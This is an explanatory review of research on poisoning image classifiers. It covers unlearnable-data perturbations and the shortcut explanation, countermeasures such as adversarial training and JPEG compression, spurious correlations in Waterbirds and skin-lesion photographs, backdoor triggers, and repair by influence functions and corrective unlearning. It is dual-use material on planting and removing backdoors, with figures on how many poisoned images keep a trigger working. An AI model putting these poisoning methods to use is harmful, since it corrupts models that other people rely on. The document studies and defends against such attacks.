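The third approach, used by Fowl and colleagues, turns the training images into adversarial examples against a network already trained on clean data. These perturbations raise that network's loss, while error-minimising noise lowers the loss. Both can ruin a new network, so Yu and colleagues looked for a property they share.

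### Linear separability

They gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear model to predict the labels from the perturbations alone. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table also gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each perturbed set.

| Perturbations | Linear model's training accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy on ordinary test images |
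|---|---|---|
| None (the model sees clean images) | 49.9% | 94.69% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 28.77% |
| NTGA | 100% | 33.29% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 19.93% |
| Adversarial examples | 91.5% (untargeted), 100% (targeted) | 6.25% |
| Synthetic patterns | Separable by design | 13.54% |

Unlike the images themselves, the perturbations are almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of their pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart. Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are shortcuts, which a network relies on for the same reason it relies on other simple features. The linear model's scores are training accuracies, so they measure how easily the perturbations can be separated, not how well the model works on new ones.

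Yu and colleagues used the synthetic patterns in the last row to test whether separability is enough to cause the damage. They generated random patterns of blocks that formed one cluster per class, scaled them down and added them to the images. This takes a few seconds and requires only the images' labels. Accuracy fell to 13.54%, lower than with DeepConfuse, NTGA or error-minimising noise.

Separability only partly explains these results. The adversarial examples that lowered accuracy to 6.25% in Fowl and colleagues' experiments were untargeted, the kind that the linear model fit least well. Yu and colleagues' patterns also needed their blocks to work. When every pixel varied separately, the patterns still came from linearly separable clusters, but networks trained with ordinary random crops and flips kept high test accuracy. Apparently, a pattern must also be easy for an image network to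 extract after cropping and flipping.

### What does the network still learn?

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer exception in autoregressive perturbations, where a fixed rule generates each value from its neighbours. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images scored only 13.77%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the perturbations, so the researchers suggest calling effective perturbations "simple" rather than "linearly separable".

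They also tested whether a poisoned network learns only the shortcut. They kept all of its layers except the last, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned nothing useful, the result should have been no better than the 35.97% they got from a network with random weights.

Retraining raised accuracy from 7.96% to 69.99% for adversarial examples and from 13.77% to 58.73% for autoregressive perturbations, but only from 24.56% to 39.56% for error-minimising noise. For one version of that noise, which adds the same pattern to every image of a class, the retrained network did slightly worse than one with random weights. For six of the eleven poisoned sets, it scored at least 10 percentage points above the random network.

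The retrained figures come from the best point in training. With autoregressive perturbations, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and then deteriorated, while with adversarial examples they kept improving. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) also reports that adversarial poisoning is weaker when training stops earlier.

These results do not give the trainer a good way around the poisoning. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on a clean 10% of CIFAR-10 alone and reached 82.30% test accuracy, so someone with 5,000 clean images would do better to train on only those. But the data owner cannot treat a low test score as proof that the network has learned nothing from the protected images.

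### How much of the shortcut explanation survives?

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, built on this explanation by using only a linear classifier to design the perturbations. Their method makes the perturbation easy for that classifier to match with the label and the rest of the image uninformative to it. Generating perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 11 hours for adversarial examples. ResNet-18 networks trained on the perturbed images scored 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and 2.26% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, while networks trained on clean images scored 92.11% and 66.00%.

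They also checked directly whether networks follow the perturbations, by adding perturbations from randomly chosen training images to ordinary test images and counting how often the network predicted the perturbation's label. It did so 96.36% of the time with their own method, 99.52% with autoregressive perturbations and 88.49% with NTGA, but only 17.97% with a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. The network may use that variant's perturbations only in combination with the images they came from, which would make them a less simple shortcut.

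Liu and colleagues propose that all these methods work by making a deep network behave more like a linear one. As evidence, they report that training on half-perturbed data from any of the eight methods made networks more vulnerable to a one-step attack, which works well when a network is nearly linear around an image. This evidence is indirect, because a network that relies on faint patterns would be easy to fool with small perturbations whether or not it had become more linear.

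Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, argue that shortcuts are only one cause. They counted the parameters that still had a marked effect on the training loss as training went on. Compared with a network trained on clean images, the count was 0.19 times as high with error-minimising noise and 1.64 times as high with adversarial examples. They conclude that adversarial examples teach a network the wrong features, while other methods stop it from learning. However, the low count with error-minimising noise does not rule out a shortcut, because any feature that brings the training loss close to zero would leave most parameters with little effect on it.

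*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers another explanation, based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It finds that mutual information falls along with accuracy for every effective method. A shortcut could produce this pattern.

The general shortcut explanation is well supported. The perturbations give the network an easy way to predict the training labels, and the network uses it in most of the methods tested. The evidence does not support the stricter claims that the shortcut must be linear or that the network learns nothing else. The word "shortcut" is also slightly misleading for adversarial examples, because their perturbations contain features that really do help to recognise one class but are paired with the label of another.

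### How complete is the effect?

The model's accuracy collapses only when almost all of the training images are perturbed. Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images and found that adding the perturbed ones did little to help or harm the model, compared with training on the clean ones alone. When 10% of the images were clean, adding the perturbed 90% raised accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%. When half were clean, adding the perturbed half lowered it from 92.48% to 92.20%.

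Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the perturbed share of the training data, $L_c$ the loss on the clean images, $\theta_t$ the weights at step $t$ and $\eta$ the step size. If the changes that the perturbed images call for are at right angles to those that the clean images call for, one small step of gradient descent changes the clean loss by about

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1}) - L_c(\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c(\theta_t)\rVert^2$$

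With 60% of the images perturbed, the clean loss falls 40% as fast as it would otherwise. Experiments support the right-angle assumption. With 40% of the training images clean, a network reached 88.56% accuracy, and the perturbed 60% added almost nothing.

Perturbing every available picture of one person can still protect that person from recognition. Yu and colleagues added synthetic patterns to the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained network recognised those 50 in only 13.6% of test images, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. A few clean photographs from another source might undo much of this protection.

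Pretraining also weakens the effect. The experiments so far started from random weights, but developers often start from a network already trained on other images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these starting points on CIFAR-10. With error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 scored 16.42% when trained from scratch and 61.82% when pretrained on ImageNet. With another method, the scores were 10.67% and 82.72%, the latter close to the 84.10% of a pretrained network trained on clean images. Replacing pretrained layers with random ones made the network steadily more vulnerable. This is expected if networks favour features that are easy to extract, because pretraining makes the shapes of objects easier to extract too. Li and colleagues then designed perturbations to overcome pretraining, which lowered the pretrained network's score to 14.40%.

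The damage also depends on how the model is trained. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, and used the labels only to fit a linear classifier at the end. Ten of the thirteen poisoning methods designed against supervised learning left accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.3% for clean images. The other three, which all used adversarial examples, reduced it to between 37.3% and 48.4%. Wang and colleagues developed new perturbations that work against both supervised and contrastive learning. Ye and colleagues found another gap in the protection, as poisoned images were still useful for training on a dataset with several tasks, such as segmenting a scene into regions.

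### Countermeasures

Because the perturbations are small, adversarial training is the obvious countermeasure. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested it on eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They also tested orthogonal projection, which needs less computation. This method trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images, then removes the directions that the classifier uses from every image. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18.

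| Training images | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per image | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
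| Synthetic patterns | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One altered pixel, the same for a whole class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy to between 84% and 87% on nine of the eleven sets, almost as high as it reached on clean images. It failed on the two sets with an altered pixel, because a single pixel can change by far more than the 8/255 the training allows. Orthogonal projection found that pixel easily but failed on adversarial examples and autoregressive perturbations.

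Even where adversarial training works, its accuracy is about 7 to 10 points lower than that of normal training on clean images, and it requires much more computation. The loss can be larger on harder data. Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%.

JPEG compression takes even less computation. It discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation, and discards more at lower quality settings. Liu and colleagues tested eight kinds of perturbation at nine quality settings. For autoregressive perturbations, accuracy rose from 53.53% at a quality of 90 to 87.64% at 30, about the same as for clean images compressed equally. Synthetic patterns were harder to remove, with accuracy of only 40.20% at a quality of 30, probably because large blocks survive compression better than fine noise. At a quality of 10, accuracy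 was between 74.64% and 83.35% for all eight kinds, compared with 83.90% for clean images.

Converting the training images to greyscale raised accuracy to 89.15% when they contained error-minimising noise, but accuracy stayed at 19.38% when they were adversarial examples. In Fowl and colleagues' tests on adversarial examples, popular augmentations such as cutting out or mixing parts of images left accuracy below 16%. A trainer who does not know which perturbations are present may therefore have to try several countermeasures. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes first checking whether a very simple network can fit the training set. A good fit would suggest that the images have been perturbed, since a linear network can fit only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10.

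Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, try to automate the choice of image changes. They train one network on the poisoned images until it depends on the shortcut, then search up to 18 kinds of change for combinations that raise its loss the most without destroying the picture's content. A new ResNet-18 trained with these combinations reached 80.0% on images with error-minimising noise and 85.88% on NTGA. Random combinations of the same changes gave 77.29% and 80.28%, so the search itself added only 2.7 and 5.6 points. Combinations learned from one kind of perturbation did worse than random ones when applied to autoregressive perturbations and DeepConfuse.

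Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress another disadvantage for the data owner, who cannot strengthen the perturbations in images that others have already downloaded. The trainer can keep those copies until someone finds a better countermeasure.

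## Why does accuracy fall on inputs that lack the feature?

A network that has learned a spurious correlation fails mainly on inputs where the spurious pattern is missing or appears with the wrong class, whereas availability poisoning makes a network fail on nearly all ordinary inputs. The failures from a spurious correlation have three possible causes, and one network can have all three. The network may have learned the core feature too weakly to classify inputs correctly without the pattern. It may have learned the core feature well but give it too little weight in the last layer. Or it may treat the absence of the pattern as evidence for another class.

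### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the bird. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. Its 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

| | Land background | Water background |
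|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water bird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network classifies worst. The average is a poor measure of this, because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training set. Water birds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a network could misclassify all of them and still average 98.8%.

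A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was trained further until it classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3%, but was only 60.0% on the worst group.

They then tried two ways of giving the rare groups more influence. Upweighting draws training images from all four groups equally often. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

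$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $P_g$ is the images in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. The table gives test results after the researchers tuned each method's settings.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
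|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Both methods require a group label for every training image. Group DRO also works poorly if the network can fit the training set perfectly, because no group then has a high training loss to reduce. With standard settings, it reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and did no better than ordinary training on photographs of celebrities. It produced larger gains with a strong penalty on large weights or a much shorter training run.

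Average accuracy fell because the background helps identify the bird when the two match 95% of the time. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models have this kind of trade-off, where relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training set.

These results show that the balance between groups matters. Both methods trained every layer, so the results don't show where in the network the fault lies.

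### When the network learns the core feature too weakly

Networks often learn the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) separates images by hand into core and spurious parts and tracks the network's output for each part during training. The output for the spurious part settles much sooner. The paper also proves, for an idealised wide network, that the spurious feature grows faster at the start of training if

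$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training samples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

The short training runs of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. After one pass through the training images, an ordinary network averaged 93.8% accuracy on the test set but only 6.7% on its worst group. Its accuracy on that group's training images was also low, at 7.1%, so it was relying almost completely on the background. After 300 passes, its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, so it had learned something about the birds. That later learning depends on the training images in which the bird and background do not match. Without them, gradient starvation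 can leave the core feature weak however long training continues.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) devised a way to check whether a network has not learned a core feature or has learned it but does not use it. They froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on balanced images, in which the spurious pattern no longer predicts the label. If the new layer can classify images by the core feature, the frozen layers must already be extracting it.

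They applied this test to images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture. The core feature was the second picture, which showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the upper digit predicted every training label, the networks scored 0% on their worst group in all three versions. A new last layer still gave high accuracy with the digits and the clothing, so the frozen layers had learned those core features. With the cars and trucks, it gave high accuracy only if the upper digit did not match the label in at least 1% of the training images.

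The network is therefore most likely to learn the core feature weakly when the pattern has no exceptions in the training data and the core feature is much harder to extract than the pattern.

### When the last layer gives the core feature too little weight

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

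| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of images | 38.4% | 94.0% |

In Waterbirds, a misleading background harms accuracy, while a missing one does little damage. Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds once the background was removed. A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong score for the wrong background can outweigh a correct score for the bird.

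If the frozen layers already recognise the birds, correcting the last layer should be enough. The researchers replaced that layer with one trained by logistic regression on held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and called the method deep feature reweighting. It raised worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds data from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the published result for group DRO, which trains the whole network. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

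The gains were smaller for language models. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are the spurious feature. It rose from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting toxic comments.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data, and did harm when they were worse balanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the two sets. Other researchers had reported that retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old, which would be hard to explain if the problem were the weights that unbalanced data produce.

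A last layer retrained at a given ratio also had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. Across the ratios tested, the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on the toxic comments. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden balancing. For example, one of the earlier studies retrained on part of the Waterbirds validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. The results from Hill and colleagues support the low-weight explanation, since the last layer's weights change with the balance of the data used to fit them.

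All of these networks had learned from other data before they were trained on the spurious correlation, so the Waterbirds networks probably had useful features for birds from the start. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, started from random weights. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds only from 67.4% to 73.3%. Group DRO, the best of the nine methods they compared, reached 76.7%. A network that starts from random weights probably can't learn to recognise birds well from fewer than 5,000 images, so its weak features limit how much retraining the last layer can help.

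They also found that a network can mix the core and spurious features before the last layer. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map of where it responds, and many networks average each map into a single number. Suppose a filter responds with a strength of 4 at a bird's wing and 6 at the water behind it. The last layer receives only the average, so it can't give the wing more weight without also giving the water more.

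To measure the effect, Chew and Wang used images of a digit stacked on a photograph. They replaced one half of the picture at a time with the same half of another image and calculated

$$\text{core share} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x)+E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right]$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is how much the network's output changes when they replace the photograph, and $E_{\text{spu}}$ is how much it changes when they replace the digit. The core share was 69.9% for an ordinary network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. When they also replaced the averaging with a trained module that can favour some locations over others, it rose to 95.2%, about the same as for a network trained on data in which the digit predicted nothing. On Waterbirds, however, the module added only 1.3 percentage points to the accuracy of last-layer retraining.

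### When the absence of the pattern counts as evidence

A network can also go wrong by drawing a correct conclusion from its training data. Suppose that benign and malignant lesions are equally common, and that half the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch. A set of 1,000 photographs would look like this:

| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 250 | 250 |
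| Malignant | 0 | 500 |

Of the 750 photographs without a patch, 250 are benign. The probability of benign therefore falls from one half to one third before the network has examined the lesion. Let $a$ be the lesion's appearance, and assume that within each class it has no connection with the patch. The odds of benign against malignant are then

$$\frac{P(\text{benign}\mid a,\text{no patch})}{P(\text{malignant}\mid a,\text{no patch})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.5}{1}\times\frac{P(a\mid\text{benign})}{P(a\mid\text{malignant})}$$

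The first fraction compares how common the classes are, and the second compares how often each class lacks a patch. Their product is one half, so the lesion's appearance must favour benign by more than 2 to 1 before the network should classify it as benign.

In a clinic that never uses patches, every photograph lacks one, so the absence of a patch carries no information and the second fraction should be 1. A lesion whose appearance favours benign by 1.5 to 1 then has a 60% chance of being benign. The network still halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance of being benign, and classifies the lesion as malignant.

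This error mainly moves mistakes from one class to the other. Suppose the lesion's appearance gives a normally distributed score with an average of +1 for benign lesions and −1 for malignant ones, and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that ignores patches would get 84.1% of each class right. One that labels a lesion benign only when the odds are at least 2 to 1 in favor of benign would get 74.3% of benign lesions and 91.1% of malignant lesions right. Its overall accuracy would be 82.7%, only 1.4 points lower, but it would send many more healthy people for further tests.

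The real skin data are less balanced, which changes the result. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) trained their network on 14,445 benign images, 46% of them with patches, and 1,914 malignant ones. The absence of a patch lowers the odds that a lesion is benign from about 7.5 to 1 to about 4 to 1, so benign is still more likely. The network correctly classified 94.3% of the benign lesions without patches but only 64.4% of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer on balanced data changed these figures to 77.7% and 85.8%. Much of that change may come from balancing the two classes and have little to do with patches.

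In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the patches more directly. They used a second network to paint skin over the patches and compared a classifier's predictions on the same lesions before and after. The classifier labelled a lesion malignant if it gave that class a probability of at least 40%.

| Benign test images | Correctly classified |
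|---|---|
| With their patches | 99.9% |
| The same images, patches painted over | 78.8% |
| Images that never had a patch | 53.7% |

Removing the patches accounts for 21.1 points of the 46.2-point difference between the top and bottom rows. The other 25.1 points separate two sets of images that both lack patches, so they probably reflect how hard the lesions are to classify. A new classifier trained with all the patches painted over correctly classified 58.6% of the benign images that had never had one, up 4.9 points. It also recognised fewer malignant lesions (86.8%, down from 90.2%), so it may simply have been more likely to label any lesion benign. In these data, treating the absence of a patch as evidence seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most.

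Adding a patch did much more harm. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches beside malignant lesions, the share the original classifier recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The difference arose because a patch in the training data ruled out cancer completely, while its absence only about halved the odds that a lesion was benign.

Le and colleagues saw no such drop when they pasted patches into malignant images. After retraining, their network recognised 98.6% of those images, compared with 85.8% of malignant images without patches. The balanced retraining data contained pasted patches only in malignant images, so the new last layer may have learned to recognise the pasting.

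The clearest evidence that networks use the absence of a feature comes from *What is Missing?* by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026). A unit can respond to a feature's absence if it receives a steady positive signal from one source and a negative signal from a detector for that feature. They looked for such units in networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50. For each unit in the ResNet-50's last feature layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted into a corner of each the small piece of image that activated it least. Average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while a random piece lowered it only to 0.16.

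They then trained networks on skin photographs with a synthetic patch on every benign image and on no malignant image. This is more extreme than the real data, because a missing patch always means the lesion is malignant. They also tested penalties that discourage the network from using the patch.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 99% | 0% |
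| Penalty if the patch affects the "benign" output | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty if the patch affects either output | 74% | 88% | 43% |
| No patches in the training data | 84% | 77% | Not reported |

Without a penalty, the network classified almost every lesion as malignant when there was no patch. Weak learning alone would not explain such one-sided errors. The first penalty stopped the patch from raising the "benign" output but not from lowering the "malignant" output. The classification depends on the difference between the two outputs, so the network could keep much of its dependence on the patch. Even with both penalties, it misclassified more than half of the malignant lesions when a patch was present.

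A missing feature can also complicate tests. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blacking out a handwritten digit does not make that part of the image neutral, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and a network may treat the empty space as a 1.

### Why a backdoor usually leaves clean accuracy intact

The absence of the trigger also counts as evidence in a network with a backdoor, but it does almost no harm there. If none of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with a red square and the label "airplane" really shows an airplane, then 5,000 of the 49,500 images without the square do. That is 10.1%, compared with 10% in the original data, so the images without the square are nearly a fair sample of ordinary images. In the skin example, two thirds of the images without a patch show malignant lesions, although only half of all the lesions are malignant.

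The changed labels also keep the network from using the trigger in place of the core feature, because the object's shape in a poisoned image indicates the true class while the trigger indicates the attacker's label. By contrast, a patch beside a benign lesion indicates the same label as the lesion, so the network can use the patch instead.

The largest difference is in how many training images still require the core feature.

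| | Backdoor with 1% of images poisoned | Skin photographs | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that the pattern is enough to classify | 1% | About 41% | 95% |
| Labels on those images | Changed | Correct | Correct |
| Images that still require the core feature | 99% | About 59% | 5% |

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied when making a network larger increases its errors on minority groups. In simulations and on two image datasets, this depended on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on the strength of the spurious signal compared with its noise. In networks large enough to fit every training image, giving the minority more weight did not help, but removing images from the majority did.

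A backdoor can lower accuracy on clean inputs if the trigger appears in enough of a class's training images. This happened when Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of one class. Because all the labels were correct, the model could rely entirely on the trigger instead of the core feature, as it can with a spurious pattern.

### When corrupted samples do not degrade performance

Yang and colleagues' first example is a network with a backdoor. It correctly classifies a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and mistakes it for a tench, a fish, only when the photograph contains the trigger. The example shows the limits of the claim that corrupted samples make networks perform worse, which often opens papers on repair, including theirs.

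Accuracy falls on inputs that contain a trigger, on groups where a spurious correlation does not hold, and on ordinary inputs after successful availability poisoning. Average accuracy under a spurious correlation may not fall if the new data resemble the training data, as they did when ordinary training beat group DRO by 3.5 points on Waterbirds. Clean accuracy does not fall when a backdoor affects only a small share of the training images, so someone repairing a typical backdoor should expect it to stay about the same at best and has to measure success by the fall in attack success rate.

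## Does erasing the corrupted samples' influence repair the network?

Erasing corrupted samples' influence means finding the training data responsible for a failure, then changing the weights to what they would have been without that data. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is exact but slow, so researchers have developed faster approximations. Many of these machine-unlearning methods come from privacy research.

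### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the removal of one training sample would change a network, without retraining it. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $N$ the number of training samples and $\ell(z)$ the loss on sample $z$. At the end of training, the samples' gradients cancel out. Removing $z$ upsets the balance, and the weights settle at approximately

$$\hat\theta_{-z} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

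The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The formula uses its inverse because weights move further where the loss is flatter. To find out whether the move would help, the repairer combines it with the gradient of $L_F$, the loss on a set $F$ of known failures:

$$\text{score}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_F^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

A positive score means that removing $z$ should lower the loss on the failures, so $z$ is a likely cause.

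The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that the removal is small. A neural network rarely meets the first two conditions exactly. Computing $H$ is also impractical, so methods used in practice approximate it. For SqueezeNet's 727,626 weights, $H$ would have more than 500 billion entries.

The third condition matters for corrupted samples because they often come in large groups. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, equal to the average of 100 training values. If one value is 10 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.1. Removing the 10 changes it by −0.1, and the formula predicts −0.099. If 40 values are 10 and the rest are 0, the average is 4. Removing all the 10s changes it by −4, but the formula predicts only −2.4. About 41% of the skin photographs have patches, so the formula could miss much of the effect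 of removing them together.

### Learning run backwards

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, derive the influence function as a special case of a broader method. They use Bayesian inference, which gives every possible setting of the weights $\theta$ a probability based on the training data $D$. When new data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by how likely the new data are under those weights. This is the basis of Bayesian continual learning, which updates a model without retraining it on the old data. To delete a set of samples $C$, the same rule divides:

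$$p(\theta \mid D\setminus C) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(C \mid \theta)}$$

If the model estimated how often a coin lands heads, the division would just subtract some tosses from the count. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a network, so Tanno and colleagues approximate them.

They also avoid having to test the deletion of every possible group of samples. Instead, they train the network once on the failures with their correct labels, which gives new weights $\hat\theta_{+F}$, and check which training samples it now predicts less well:

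$$\tilde r(z) = \log p(z\mid\hat\theta) - \log p(z\mid\hat\theta_{+F})$$

A high score means that a sample conflicts with the failures. Suppose the training set contains a 7 labelled "1". If the probability of that label falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the network learns from the failures, the score is $\log(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.1$. A correctly labelled 7 whose label rises in probability from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about −0.05.

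Both the scoring and the deletion use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a continual-learning method that discourages changes to weights that matter for the old data. For scoring, it maximises

$$\log p(F\mid\theta) - \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} G\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

where $G$, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. For deletion, $-\log p(C\mid\theta)$ replaces the first term, so the computer makes the unwanted samples less likely while keeping the important weights near their old values. Taking one step towards the solution of the scoring problem, without solving it fully, gives the ordinary influence function.

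Tanno and colleagues tested whether erasing the corrupted samples' influence repairs a network, using 3,000 MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. They swapped some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cat and dog. They then used half of the resulting test errors to score the training samples and kept the other half to check the repair. Their method found the wrong labels earlier than two other influence methods did. Fine-tuning without the highest-scoring samples also corrected more of the held-back errors, without reducing accuracy on other test images.

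Uncorrupted samples sometimes caused the failures. In another test, the team added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes. The method mostly picked out ambiguous images, such as badly written digits, rather than the noisy ones. Removing all the noisy images fixed few of the errors. When the team added adversarial images with wrong labels instead, removing them all helped considerably, but removing the samples chosen by most of the scoring methods helped much more.

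Deletion with EWC was less impressive than the scoring. After removing the top 15% of samples, it corrected up to 5 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 failures than an earlier one-step method, while the best accuracy on other images fell by less than one point. The researchers treated ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data as an upper bound for both methods.

None of these experiments involved a trigger or a patch that accompanied correct labels. The method also needs known failures to start from, and someone who buys a network with a backdoor usually doesn't know of any.

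### What a corrupted sample still teaches

Making a sample less likely is sensible when its label is wrong. But a photograph of a benign lesion with a coloured patch beside it is correctly labelled, so erasing its influence also erases evidence about what benign lesions look like.

In the earlier two-feature classifier, every training example moves the weights in the direction $(1, 3)$. Erasing examples moves them back along the same line, perhaps from $(0.5, 1.5)$ to $(0.3, 0.9)$. The classifier becomes less confident, but the shortcut still supplies 90% of its score. A useful repair would remove only the shortcut's weight. Clean examples, which lack the shortcut, could be used to identify the weight to keep because they move the weights in the direction $(1, 0)$.

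Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, develop a method that uses a set of clean samples to identify harmful training data, separates the useful information in those data from the harmful, and uses the useful part to improve the network. The method also addresses identification errors, since wrongly flagging clean samples would otherwise cause the repairer to erase good data.

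Their method did better than the alternatives they tested at both finding harmful data and correcting failures. The difference was clearest when harmful samples were hard to identify and many good samples were flagged with them. In those cases, their method improved the network while the others made it worse. The improvement depends on having clean samples as well as a list of corrupted ones.

### When the repairer finds only some of the samples

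In privacy cases, the people who ask for deletion identify the data to remove. Someone repairing a poisoned network has to find the corrupted samples, which is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) studies what happens when the search finds only some of them.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 training images (1% of the training set) and labeled them all as one class. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and measured how often the repaired network correctly classified new images with the same white pixels.

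Retraining from scratch worked best when the researchers had identified every poisoned image. But when they had identified only 80%, the 100 poisoned images left in the training set were enough to preserve the backdoor. The trends were similar when they poisoned only 100 images in total. Methods that approximate retraining failed too, because they also learn from the remaining data.

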